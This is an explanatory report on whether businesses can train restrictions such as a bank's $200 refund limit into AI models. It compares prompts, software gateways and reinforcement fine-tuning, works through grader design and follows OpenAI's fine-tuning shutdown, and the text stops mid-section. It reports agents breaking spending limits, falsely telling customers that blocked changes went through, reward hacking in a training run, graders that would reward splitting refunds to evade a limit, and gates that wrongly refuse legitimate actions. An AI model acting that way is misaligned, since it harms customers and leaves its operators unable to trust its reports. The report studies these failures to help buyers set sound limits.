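# Customer-Run Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and Custom Models: Can Buyers Train Their Restrictions into AI Models?

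## The places where a buyer can restrict a model

AI developers and cloud providers sell services that adapt a general AI model to a single customer's needs through further training. The customer supplies examples or a way of scoring answers, and the provider uses them to produce a private copy that behaves differently from the original. Providers usually market these services as a way to get a model that does some task better or more cheaply, but a cautious customer may instead want one that reliably does less than the original.

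Suppose a bank runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant may refund a disputed charge of up to $200 on its own but must send anything larger to a member of staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that call for human oversight. The assistant is an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses the next step and calls software tools to carry it out. It has a model, tools and written instructions, and the bank can build its rule into any of the three.

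Training changes only the model. A model consists of weights, an enormous list of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a year of conversations about refund limits leaves the model as it was unless someone trains it on the transcripts. A customer who pays for further training starts from a base model and gets a model variant, a copy with altered weights that serves only that customer. The shared model is the general product that all customers use.

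That gives the bank four places for its rule.

| Where the rule sits | Who can change it | Can an unusual input defeat it? | After a model upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at run time | The bank, in minutes | Yes | The text carries over; its effect may differ |
| Software outside the model | The bank's security or compliance staff | Not by wording alone, though a badly written rule leaves gaps | The rule stays in force |
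| Weights of a private variant | The bank, through a new training job | Yes | The bank must train again |
| Weights of the shared model | Only the developer | Yes | Depends on the developer's next training run |

### Instructions and software

The cheapest option is a sentence in the system prompt, the text that the bank's software sends to the model before every conversation. The model may not always obey it, and the current evidence is mixed. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models in simulated companies, where a gateway recorded and blocked every change they attempted. In one refund task, which closely resembles the bank's rule, the agent may offer a small credit but needs approval for a larger refund. Nobody has given that approval, and the customer demands far more than the limit. In three attempts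 at each of six refund and order tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra committed no violations, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of its 18 runs.

Those 12 may not have been broken limits, because the researchers also counted false statements to customers. In one task, the violation was obeying a company instruction to mislead the customer about a refund. Across the benchmark, only 13 of the 918 runs with a violation involved an action that a stated policy forbade, while 290 involved false claims. The setup may explain part of that gap, since in at least one refund task the agent had no tool that could pay a credit. Still, a bank that relies on instructions has to worry both about improper payments and about its assistant telling a customer that staff are reviewing a refund when no one on staff knows about it.

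Models seem to have more trouble with procedure than with results. On *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of regulated customer-service work, seven models reached the right outcome in 94.29% of banking runs but reached it by the required process in only 5.71%. Some of the process rules only set the order of two look-ups, so the 5.71% figure probably overstates the harm. Compliance also depends on the software around the model, as well as the model and the prompt. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing this software alters an unchanged model's compliance with banking conduct rules, and that the effect varies by model.

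A restriction written in the prompt stays there after a model upgrade, but it may not have the same effect. OpenAI warns in its *Model optimization* guide that behavior changes from one model version to the next. Newer models are also not always more obedient. In Sadon and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 committed violations in 51% of its runs, compared with 48% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

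The bank can instead put the limit in the software between the model and the payment system. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells such a layer. The model proposes a refund, and a gateway checks the proposal against the bank's policy and either allows or refuses it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this enforcement as deterministic, so it does not depend on the model's judgment or the agent's design. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can write the rules without touching the agent's code. A sample rule in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* permits refunds of less than 200, which nearly matches the bank's rule but would refuse a refund of exactly $200.

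A customer can't get around this check by rewording a request, because it uses only the amount and not the conversation. It can still miss cases its author didn't foresee. Standard rules of this kind check one request at a time, so two refunds of $150 both pass. A rule that keeps a running total prevents this if it counts the right events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 get past a $5,000 cap because the rule adds up completed transfers instead of requested ones. AWS also notes in *Authoring temporal policies* that the total covers only one session and that the caller supplies the session's ID. Depending on how the bank assigns those IDs, a customer who opens a second chat might get a second allowance.

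Even so, the gain over instructions alone can be large. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared an agent that had a written policy only in its prompt with the same agent behind a software gate that enforced rules compiled from the policy. On τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, the gate cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The agent ran on a fairly small model, so a bank with a leading model would probably start from a lower rate. The 66.3% airline figure also drops to 36.8% on a more lenient reading of one clause.

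Gates also fail by refusing legitimate work. In the same project, a language model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the tools that authenticate users. Another draft rule refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their task correctly. A bank can find these faults by testing, and once it has fixed them they stay fixed. The gate stays in place after a model upgrade as long as the refund tool keeps its name and arguments.

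### Training a private variant

Three training methods could train the rule into a variant's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the bank supplies examples of correct answers, such as a few hundred transcripts in which the assistant hands a $350 request to staff, and training makes similar answers more likely. OpenAI recommends this method for correcting failures to follow instructions, among other uses, and that use is the closest to the bank's aim. In preference training, each example pairs a better answer with a worse one to the same request, here a handover and an improper refund. The common form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which OpenAI recommends for tone and politeness, for example, and advises against for learning completely new tasks.

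Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model produces several answers to each request, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a simple program or another model. OpenAI and others call the service reinforcement fine-tuning when the customer defines the grader. In a 2025 talk written up by the conference organizer AI Engineer, an OpenAI engineer summed up the three methods as imitation, "more like this, less like that" and "learn to figure it out".

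All three shift probabilities, so after any of them the variant should hand over more of the requests that resemble its training material. The bank has to test the variant to learn how it treats a customer who writes in dialect or who insists that a supervisor has already agreed.

Changing the rule is slower too. If the bank trains in a $200 limit and later raises it to $300, it needs new data and a new training job. It could avoid this by training the variant to follow whatever limit the prompt states, but then the rule depends on both the weights and the prompt. The provider also decides whether a training job can run at all and how long the resulting variant stays available. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, and its fine-tuned variants work only until their base model shuts down. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for one small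 model, gpt-4.1-nano. A bank that trains an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, avoids the shutdown date but still has to repeat the training when it wants a newer model.

### The shared model

Only the developer can change the weights of the shared model, and it does so for all its customers at once. The bank can only request a change.

A $200 refund limit would make no sense in the shared model, since the next customer's limit may be $500 and a third may have none. The shared model could sensibly learn a more general tendency, such as respecting any spending limit that a business states, or fetching a person before an irreversible payment. A developer could train that tendency in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace with graders, by setting a different limit in each exercise. The bank's own rule would then be one instance among thousands.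 Every customer would benefit, and the tendency would last through upgrades for as long as the developer kept such exercises in its frontier training runs, which produce its most capable shared models. It would still not be a guarantee, because it might fail on unusual inputs, as a private variant might.

### Knowledge, accuracy and restriction

"Customization" covers three aims, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. A bank may want to add knowledge, such as its fee schedule. It seldom needs training for that, because its software can look up the current schedule and put it in the prompt, where staff can also correct it. It may instead want the model to do a task more accurately, such as sorting complaints into categories. Vendors' documentation deals mostly with this aim. OpenAI's examples for reinforcement fine-tuning include medical diagnosis and finding relevant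 passages in case law.

Restrictions need to be judged by a different standard than task accuracy. Raising the share of correctly sorted complaints from 90% to 95% is a success for the bank, but an assistant that complies with the refund limit 95% of the time still mishandles one oversized request in twenty. Customers who learn which wording works will use it again. An average score on typical requests hides these failures. The aims can also conflict, because a grader that rewards the assistant for settling complaints quickly will reward generous refunds unless the bank includes the limit in the score.

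### Blocking an action and training against it

A hard limit makes an action impossible whatever the model produces, while a trained tendency makes the model less likely to attempt it. Suppose a customer claims that a supervisor approved a $900 refund by phone this morning. With a trained tendency, the outcome depends on whether the model accepts the claim. With a hard limit, the software checks for a recorded approval, finds none, and blocks the refund. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar case, in which a retail bank requires a supervisor's approval within the previous 30 minutes for refunds above $500. The rule matches each approval to an individual charge, so an approval for one refund can't be used for another.

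Software outside the model is not always a hard limit. Filters that read free text, such as the AWS check for Social Security numbers, return a confidence score that the rule compares with a threshold, and the score can be wrong. Human approval comes closer to a hard limit. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the model can still decide that a cancellation or a payment is needed, but the run pauses until someone approves it. This also covers the other half of the bank's rule, the handover to a person. If the gateway simply refuses the action, the handover is left to the model.

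Hard limits restrict a model's actions but not what it tells users. The gateway in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark blocked every change, and in most tasks it returned an error stating that nothing had changed. Each of the 19 models still made at least one false claim, typically that the change had gone through. In 10 of 57 runs of one task, models told a clinic that a patient's allergy record had been updated. A bank could likewise block every unauthorized refund and still have an assistant that promises them to customers.

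Some rules are also hard to write as a condition that software can check. AWS gives the example of requiring agents to always act in the customer's best financial interest, and assigns that rule to the agent's instructions, evaluations and training. Training can therefore at most supplement a gate for the $200 limit, and the case for it is stronger for rules that no gate can express.

### What evidence would settle the two questions

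Only a controlled experiment can show whether customer-run training makes a model variant follow a buyer's restrictions. Service documentation can establish only that a provider accepts the bank's examples or grader. A useful experiment compares the trained variant with the same base model given the rule in its prompt, and tests both on requests unlike the training material, such as split refunds, false claims of approval, and long and angry conversations. It also has to check that the variant still pays legitimate refunds under $200 and that the rest of its behavior has not changed. A customer's report that accuracy rose after training does not show whether the rule holds.

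A buyer's custom variant stays separate from the shared models that developers build for everyone, so its training could reach those models only if the provider reused the examples, graders or simulated tasks behind it. Contracts and data terms show whether a provider may reuse this material, but not whether it did or whether the material changed anything. The best evidence of that would be a developer's own account of what went into a frontier training run. The next best would be purchases of training environments, which reveal the kinds of workplace rules developers will pay to have their models practice.

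## Service documentation: how reinforcement fine-tuning turns a rule into a reward

To train its $200 refund limit into a model through reinforcement fine-tuning, the bank has to express the limit as a score. It supplies customer requests and a grader, but no example answers.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the procedure step by step, although OpenAI is closing the service. The guide lists only one supported model, o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents almost the same service with the same main kinds of grader, and Amazon offers a similar one for its Nova models, so the method matters beyond OpenAI.

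### From a file of requests to a private variant

The bank's dataset is a text file with one request per line. Each line holds the conversation so far and any extra fields the grader needs, such as the disputed amount and whether a supervisor has approved the refund. The model receives only the conversation. OpenAI advises starting with a few dozen to a few hundred lines and accepts up to 50,000. The bank also supplies a test file of up to 1,000 lines.

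If the assistant pays refunds through a software tool, the bank lists that tool on every line, and the grader scores the call the model proposes. In OpenAI's self-serve version, the model answers once and the exchange ends, as a developer who tried the service explains in the forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*. A line can include the earlier messages of a long argument, but the model gets no practice handling the customer's reaction to its reply.

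The false claims that Sadon and colleagues recorded often followed an error message stating that nothing had changed. Microsoft requires every conversation in the file to end with a user's message, so the bank can't end a conversation at the gateway's refusal and score the model's next words. It would have to add a follow-up from the customer, such as "So has it gone through?"

Newer services loosen this limit. AI Engineer describes the beta of OpenAI's version for agents, in which the model can call tools that the customer hosts during training, and each finished attempt can be sent to the customer's own scoring program. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer's computers run the whole conversation and return it for training. The bank could connect either service to a simulated payment system and a simulated customer.

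Once the bank starts the job, the system works through the file in batches and updates the weights after each one. OpenAI doesn't publish how many answers it samples per request, and its settings reference page, *Methods*, offers only a multiplier on the computing power spent exploring answers. The sample configuration in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* uses four answers per request. The number of passes through the file is also a choice. In December 2024 the Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* described the method as making hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few examples, while OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five passes.

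The system periodically scores the model on the test file and saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that stage. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average test score. The bank can pause the job, try out the current copy and resume. If the finished model passes OpenAI's safety tests, it gets its own ID, and the bank's software calls it like any other OpenAI model. Calls cost less if the bank has agreed to share its training data.

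### The update to the weights

OpenAI calls the change to the weights a policy-gradient update and gives few details. Interconnects quotes an OpenAI employee who said that customers get the same training algorithms that OpenAI used to create its o1 models. One of the simplest methods of this type, REINFORCE, appears in Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. In slightly simpler notation, the update is:

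**Δθ = α × average of [ (r − b) × ∇ log p(y | x) ]**

The average runs over the sampled answers, and the symbols mean the following:

- x is the request, and y is one of the model's answers to it.
- θ stands for all the model's weights, and Δθ for the change to them.
- p(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, gives answer y to request x.
- ∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It lists, for every weight, how strongly a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of y.
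- r is the grader's score for y.
- b is the baseline, an estimate of the score the model typically gets.
- α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

The update makes an answer more likely if it scores above the baseline, because r − b is then positive, and less likely if it scores below.

A common baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same request. *Back to Basics* (2024) tests this method, called leave-one-out, on language models. Suppose the bank's grader gives 0.5 for handing a $350 request to staff and 0 for paying it, and three of four sampled answers hand it over. The payment scores 0 against a baseline of 0.5, so its multiplier is −0.5. Each handover scores 0.5 against a baseline of 0.33, so its multiplier is about +0.17. The update pushes strongly away from the payment and gently toward each handover.

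If all four answers get the same score, whether 0, 0.5 or 1, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. A grader can therefore train a restriction only if the model produces both answers that keep the rule and answers that break it, and the grader scores them differently.

Training a model to maximize the score can also damage the rest of its behavior. Zhao and colleagues list degenerate text and loss of variety among the results, and note that developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from the original. Such a penalty would be useful to a bank that wants its assistant unchanged apart from the refund rule, but the reinforcement settings on OpenAI's reference page don't include one. AWS's sample configuration includes a related penalty but sets it to zero.

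### Kinds of grader

OpenAI's *Graders* describes four basic types and a way to combine them.

| Grader | How it scores an answer | What the bank could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| String check | 1 or 0, by comparing text | Whether the model called the handover tool |
| Text similarity | 0 to 1, by closeness to a reference text | Whether a handover message resembles the approved wording |
| Score model | A number from another AI model that follows written instructions | Whether the reply falsely promises the customer money |
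| Python | A number from a program that the buyer writes | Whether the refunds add up to more than $200 |
| Multigrader | A formula that combines the other scores | Whether the answer both keeps the rule and helps the customer |

A string check can't test whether 350 is more than 200, so the refund limit needs a short Python program. OpenAI runs the program for at most two minutes and without network access, so the program can't look up a customer's account. Any fact it needs, such as a recorded approval, has to be in the dataset.

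OpenAI's own example trains o4-mini to answer questions about the security practices of a fictional company called Copernicus. The model returns a verdict, which is "yes", "no" or "needs review", and a short explanation. A string check compares the verdict with the correct one. A second model, GPT-4o, rates the explanation from 0 to 1 with the help of the company's policy and some sample ratings. The multigrader gives each part half the weight:

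**score = 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation**

One question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't mention this, so the correct verdict is "needs review". A model that answers "yes" gets 0 for the verdict. If it explains that the company encrypts data in transit and at rest, that explanation gets 0.5 in the sample ratings, and the total is 0.25. The correct verdict with a vague explanation rated 0.25 scores 0.625, and the correct verdict with an accurate explanation scores 1. This partial credit follows OpenAI's advice to produce a smooth score instead of a pass or fail.

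The "compliant" part measures whether the model reached the right verdict about a document, not whether the model itself obeyed a rule. The document's text appears only in the grader's instructions, not in the sample training questions. The model can learn the policy's contents only through its scores, so the example is closer to adding knowledge than to imposing a restriction. If the bank copied this design, its $200 figure would exist only in the variant's weights.

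### The refund limit as a grader

The bank could still use the formula with its two parts redefined. "Rule kept" is 1 unless the model pays out more than $200 without a recorded approval. "Task done" is 1 if the customer gets the full refund in this exchange.

When following the rule and completing the task have equal weight, paying a forbidden $350 refund scores 0.5 because it completes the task but breaks the rule. Handing the request to staff also scores 0.5 because it follows the rule but leaves the task unfinished. Since the scores are equal, the model learns nothing about the limit.

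OpenAI's multigraders also allow multiplication, which removes the tie:

**score = rule kept × (0.5 + 0.5 × task done)**

| Request and answer | Rule kept | Task done | Equal weights | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $350, model pays | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $350, model hands over | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $120, model pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $120, model hands over | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A forbidden refund now loses to a handover by 0.5, and a needless handover loses to an allowed refund by the same margin.

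The bank could instead keep the sum and give the rule more weight. With 0.8 for the rule and 0.2 for the task, handing over the $350 request scores 0.8 and paying it scores 0.2. But needlessly handing over a $120 request also scores 0.8, against 1 for paying it, so a model that sends everyone to staff loses little reward. Giving the task more weight is worse. With 0.4 for the rule and 0.6 for the task, the forbidden refund scores 0.6 and the handover 0.4, so training teaches the model to break the limit.

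Another remedy is to define the task more carefully. If each line of the dataset records the correct action, "task done" can mean handing over the $350 request and paying the $120 one. Equal weights then work, because handing over the $350 request scores 1 and paying it scores 0. A program can fill in the correct actions for a numeric limit, but someone at the bank has to decide each case when the rule is vaguer.

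Several plausible versions of this grader would reward the model for evading the rule. The sample grader for tool calls in OpenAI's guide checks only the first call in an answer. If the bank's grader checked only the first refund against the limit but added up all the refunds to decide whether the customer had received the full amount, an answer that split a $350 refund into two of $175 would score 1, twice the score for handing the dispute to staff. The grader has to apply the limit to the total. If it counts the task as done when any refund goes out, the model can also score 1 by refunding $200 of a $350 dispute, without the dispute ever reaching staff.

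Bugs in the grader can have a similar effect. OpenAI scores an answer 0 if the Python grader crashes on it. A grader that looks up the refund amount without first checking that there is a refund would crash on every handover, so a handover would score no better than a forbidden payment. The bank could notice the bug, because OpenAI reports how often a grader fails and stops the job if it fails too often.

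A program that reads only the tool calls also can't tell an honest handover from one in which the assistant falsely says the $350 is on its way, so both score 0.5. To train against false promises, the bank needs an AI judge and another factor in the formula. AWS recommends testing such a judge on sample answers and using it only if it agrees with people at least as often as they agree with one another.

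Another problem is that OpenAI ranks checkpoints by average score, which can favor a checkpoint that breaks the rule. Suppose half of the test requests exceed the limit. A checkpoint that pays every allowed refund but also 4% of the forbidden ones averages 0.74. A checkpoint that never pays a forbidden refund but needlessly escalates 5% of the allowed ones averages 0.7375, so it ranks lower. A cautious bank would probably prefer the second. The bank can at least track compliance with the rule separately, because OpenAI reports a score for each grader inside a multigrader.

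### Restrictions that fit the conditions

One OpenAI page lists conditions under which reinforcement fine-tuning is worth trying, and another, *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, adds more. Both focus mainly on task performance, and the conditions apply differently to restrictions.

A grader has to score each answer without a person in the loop. A refund limit is easy to grade, but a gate can already enforce it. AWS's example of acting in the customer's best financial interest may be too hard to grade, because even an AI judge could get it wrong. Rules of intermediate difficulty, such as a ban on false promises, are more promising. An AI judge can recognize a false promise during training, and the variant may then make fewer of them in use, without the delay of judging every live reply.

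Experts working independently must also reach the same answer, and OpenAI adds that they should have only the instructions and information that the model gets. Its own Copernicus example fails this test as written, because the question alone doesn't show whether the company has a security team. The condition gives the bank a reason to state the limit in each training conversation. If the limit differs between conversations, the model can score well only by following the stated figure.

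The refund decision has only two main outcomes, so a model can hand over the right request for the wrong reason, perhaps because the customer sounds angry. OpenAI passes a grader the model's answer and tool calls but not its reasoning, so a lucky answer gets full credit. The bank can make guessing harder by including polite customers with large claims and furious ones with small claims.

The mix of requests also matters. OpenAI warns that a model may simply guess the most common label. If 90% of the bank's lines exceed the limit, a model that hands over every request averages 0.5 under the multiplied formula, while a perfect one averages only 0.55. Only the remaining tenth of the requests can correct this habit.

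OpenAI also recommends smooth scores, and one of its engineers repeated the advice in a talk that InfoQ (2025) reported. A limit, however, is pass or fail. If the starting model pays every oversized request, all its answers score 0 and training has no better answers to reinforce. The bank could give forbidden refunds a score between 0 and 0.25 that falls as the excess grows, so a $210 refund would score higher than a $900 one. A handover would still score highest, but during training the model might settle on slightly excessive refunds before it tries a handover.

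### Rare violations

The starting model must also score between the minimum and the maximum. AWS suggests that training may be unnecessary if the model already earns more than 95% of the reward, recommends supervised fine-tuning first if it scores 0%, and warns that the method struggles when fewer than 5% of examples earn a reward.

For a restriction, though, the last few percent matter most and are the hardest to reach, because the update uses only the answers the model happens to produce.

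Suppose the model breaks the limit in 2% of its answers to oversized requests, and the system samples eight answers to each. All eight will keep the rule about 85% of the time (0.98 to the eighth power), so only about 15% of requests will produce a violation. For the rest, the rule part of the score is the same for all eight answers, so the update contains no direct information about the limit. With AWS's four samples, the share of requests that produce a violation drops to about 8%.

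The signal also fades as training succeeds. Once only 0.2% of answers break the rule, fewer than 2% of requests produce a violation among eight samples. Zhao and colleagues tested this effect on DistilGPT2, a very small language model. They gave it one prompt and let it add at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could calculate the exact probability that its output contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress.

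The proposed alternative trains a second model to produce low-scoring answers, then directly lowers the first model's probability of giving them. In the same test, it made bad outputs much less likely with almost no change in average score. It needs about twice as much computation per step. The test was tiny, so it is better evidence of the problem than of how well the method would work on a leading model. The settings OpenAI documents for its service include nothing comparable.

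A buyer can also take the cruder option of choosing harder requests. The 2% calculation treats every request as equally risky, but real violations probably cluster around certain situations, such as false claims of approval. If the model gets a request wrong half the time, 99% of groups of eight answers to it will contain both right and wrong ones. OpenAI advises giving rare cases extra weight. AWS offers an optional feature that predicts how often the model will succeed on each request and by default favors requests with predicted success rates nearest 50%. AWS recommends the feature for datasets of more than 5,000 requests.

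This approach depends on the bank knowing what provokes a violation, which is already difficult for some models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra committed no violations on the refund and order tasks in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark, so similar tasks would give it almost nothing to learn from. The bank would need to invent more tempting requests, and it could not be sure that customers would make the same ones.

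### The provider's safety checks

OpenAI checks customer training at two points. An automated screening examines both data files when the job starts. After training, OpenAI tests the variant in 13 safety categories:

- policy-violating advice
- hate
- hateful threats
- threatening harassment
- illicit activity
- propaganda
- self-harm instructions
- expressions of intent to self-harm
- sexual content
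- sexual content involving minors
- violence
- sensitive data
- highly sensitive data

Each category has a pass threshold. If too many test answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the variant from deployment and names the category.

These tests enforce the provider's rules. A variant that pays a $900 refund to anyone who asks could pass all 13, because none of them covers the bank's instructions on refunds or anything else. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations. The tests give a buyer some protection if training has made the variant more likely to produce dangerous material in one of the listed categories.

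Automated screening of training data could also hinder a cautious buyer. A bank that wants its assistant to refuse requests for help with money laundering needs training conversations in which customers ask for it, and the screen might flag them. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, written by a developer, suggests that the moderation may hinder some safety research and that OpenAI might lift it on request.

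### Published results

According to OpenAI's documentation, a buyer can write a refund limit into a grader, multiply the rest of the score by the result of that check, and receive a private variant of the model. In their guides to the method, neither OpenAI nor AWS reports testing whether such a variant keeps to the limit.

Both companies advertise related uses. OpenAI says graders can measure policy compliance and lists enforcing content moderation policies among its use cases. AWS recommends the method for following complex business rules. Content moderation, however, tests how accurately a model applies a rule to someone else's text. Doing this well doesn't show that the model will respect a limit on its own actions when a customer pushes against that limit.

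The most detailed training run in OpenAI's documentation is also about accuracy. In this 2025 example, o4-mini had to name the most likely outcome of a medical case in exactly one phrase. OpenAI trained it on 100 cases and tested it on 100 others. The initial grader compared the wording of each answer with a reference answer, and the model's score hardly changed.

The second grader was GPT-4.1, which added points for matching terms, synonyms and diseases in the same family. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, but the model had learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, although the prompt still demanded a single phrase. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the grader was meant to measure. It is a warning for the bank, because the training made the model worse at obeying a plain written restriction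 that the grader didn't enforce.

OpenAI then wrote another grader, its third, with stricter scoring and examples of wrong answers. The resulting variant averaged about 0.72 on the test cases, compared with about 0.67 for the original o4-mini. That gain is modest, and OpenAI measured it with the same grader it had used for training. OpenAI had also checked the grader with another AI model, o3, instead of medical experts, so the result doesn't show that doctors would prefer the variant's answers.

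A buyer that watches only its own grader's scores is more likely to miss a loophole. Microsoft advises customers to suspect reward hacking if training and test scores drift far apart. But a loophole that works on any request would raise both scores together, since the same grader produces both. OpenAI recommends a better test, in which human experts also score the answers and the customer looks for cases where the grader gives much higher scores than the experts do.

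*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes another small test, which trained a model to write jokes. The reward was a relevance score multiplied by a humor score, much as the bank would multiply by its rule. It rose only slightly over five passes through 300 topics, though the run hadn't quite finished. The jokes were crammed with lists of topic-related terms, which the author attributed to the relevance score. The author also knew of no standard benchmark for comparing such services.

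## Service documentation: which customization services exist and how long their models last

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI shut down o4-mini, the only base model it had publicly offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. A bank that had used the method to train its refund limit into a variant of o4-mini would have lost that variant the same day. Microsoft and Amazon still sell comparable training, and some of their terms let a variant last longer.

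### OpenAI's services, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, which let customers upload example answers and receive a private variant of the model. At its developer conference that November, OpenAI announced a Custom Model program for customers with larger needs, in which a dedicated group of its researchers would train a model for one customer's field.

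The program had two branches by April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). In assisted fine-tuning, OpenAI's technical staff helped the customer with training data, tests and settings that the self-serve service didn't offer. For a custom-trained model, OpenAI changed the training process to teach the model a large body of the customer's material. OpenAI recommended this for organizations with millions of examples or billions of tokens of their own data. The legal software company Harvey, for example, added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens about case law. The bank's refund rule fits in a sentence, so it wouldn't need a custom-trained model. Assisted fine-tuning would suit it better, mainly for the help with tests.

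By then, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of variants through the self-serve service. OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organizations would eventually have customized models.

Reinforcement fine-tuning followed in December 2024 as a limited trial, which Neowin's *Microsoft announces major update to model fine-tuning in Azure AI Foundry* calls an alpha program. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, later recommended the method for implementing custom rules, among other uses. In May 2025 OpenAI opened the method to the public with o4-mini as the base model. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* warned that fine-tuned models may be easier to jailbreak, meaning to prompt into breaking their safety rules.

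OpenAI had released o4-mini weeks before, so the first customers trained a current model, but a year later o4-mini was still the only choice. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down o4-mini and its variants in October, and on May 7 it announced that it was ending the whole self-serve fine-tuning platform. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* called the o4-mini shutdown date the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed.

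OpenAI is closing fine-tuning to new jobs in three stages, which it lists with its planned shutdowns. From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. From July 2, the same applied to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. After January 6, 2027, nobody can start a new job. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

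These notices cover the self-serve platform. OpenAI put a note about the closing at the top of its 2024 post on custom models, but the note doesn't mention the models OpenAI builds under negotiated agreements, so it is unclear whether a large customer can still commission one.

### OpenAI's reason for closing

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. In 2025, OpenAI's guide for companies had still likened a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit.

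For a cautious buyer, the email amounts to advice to put restrictions in the prompt. Some evidence supports that advice, such as GPT-6 Astra's clean record on the refund and order tasks in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark. But following instructions and formats on ordinary requests is easier than holding to a limit while a customer argues, lies or keeps rewording the request. The passages Sawers quotes contain no figures for either skill.

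Other observers put more weight on cost. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with better prompts, tools and quality checks. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, says a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever with their own specialists and hardware, while most others leave the model alone and improve the software around it. A developer in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. All these explanations are compatible with OpenAI's own, and none implies that a trained-in rule fails.

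Microsoft has drawn the opposite lesson from the same progress. Its *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) argues that every organization now has access to the same leading models, so a business stands out by what it does with its own data, expertise and feedback. Each company's argument favors what it sells, since OpenAI sells shared models and Microsoft sells tools for customizing them.

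### The end of the o4-mini variants

In August 2026 OpenAI listed October 23 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. endoflife.date, a community-run tracker of software support, records that o4-mini ended on that date, and by November 18 OpenAI had removed the model from its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI's policy is to shut down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base model, so those will have ended too. The only exception OpenAI mentions is that its sales team can sometimes arrange dedicated computing capacity for customers who want to keep a retired model.

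Without such an arrangement, every restriction that customers had trained through OpenAI's public reinforcement service stopped working on the same day. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra, a shared model, as the replacement, and added no new models to the fine-tuning platform while closing it. The bank would have had to move its limit back into the prompt or rely on a gateway.

The bank would still have its training requests and grader, which it could use to test how well the new model obeys the written rule. It might have had to rebuild the test first, because OpenAI was also closing Evals, its product for running such tests. Existing tests became read-only on October 31, and the full shutdown was scheduled for November 30. OpenAI directed customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

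Customers who used supervised fine-tuning have a little longer. On October 14, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on January 14, 2027, together with their fine-tuned versions. If the remaining customers can train these models until the platform closes to new jobs on January 6, a model fine-tuned on the last day will work for about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although on the same page it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. It gives no reason for the shorter period. A buyer that depends on a trained-in restriction should therefore plan for less warning than the stated minimum.

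### Why a variant depends on its base model

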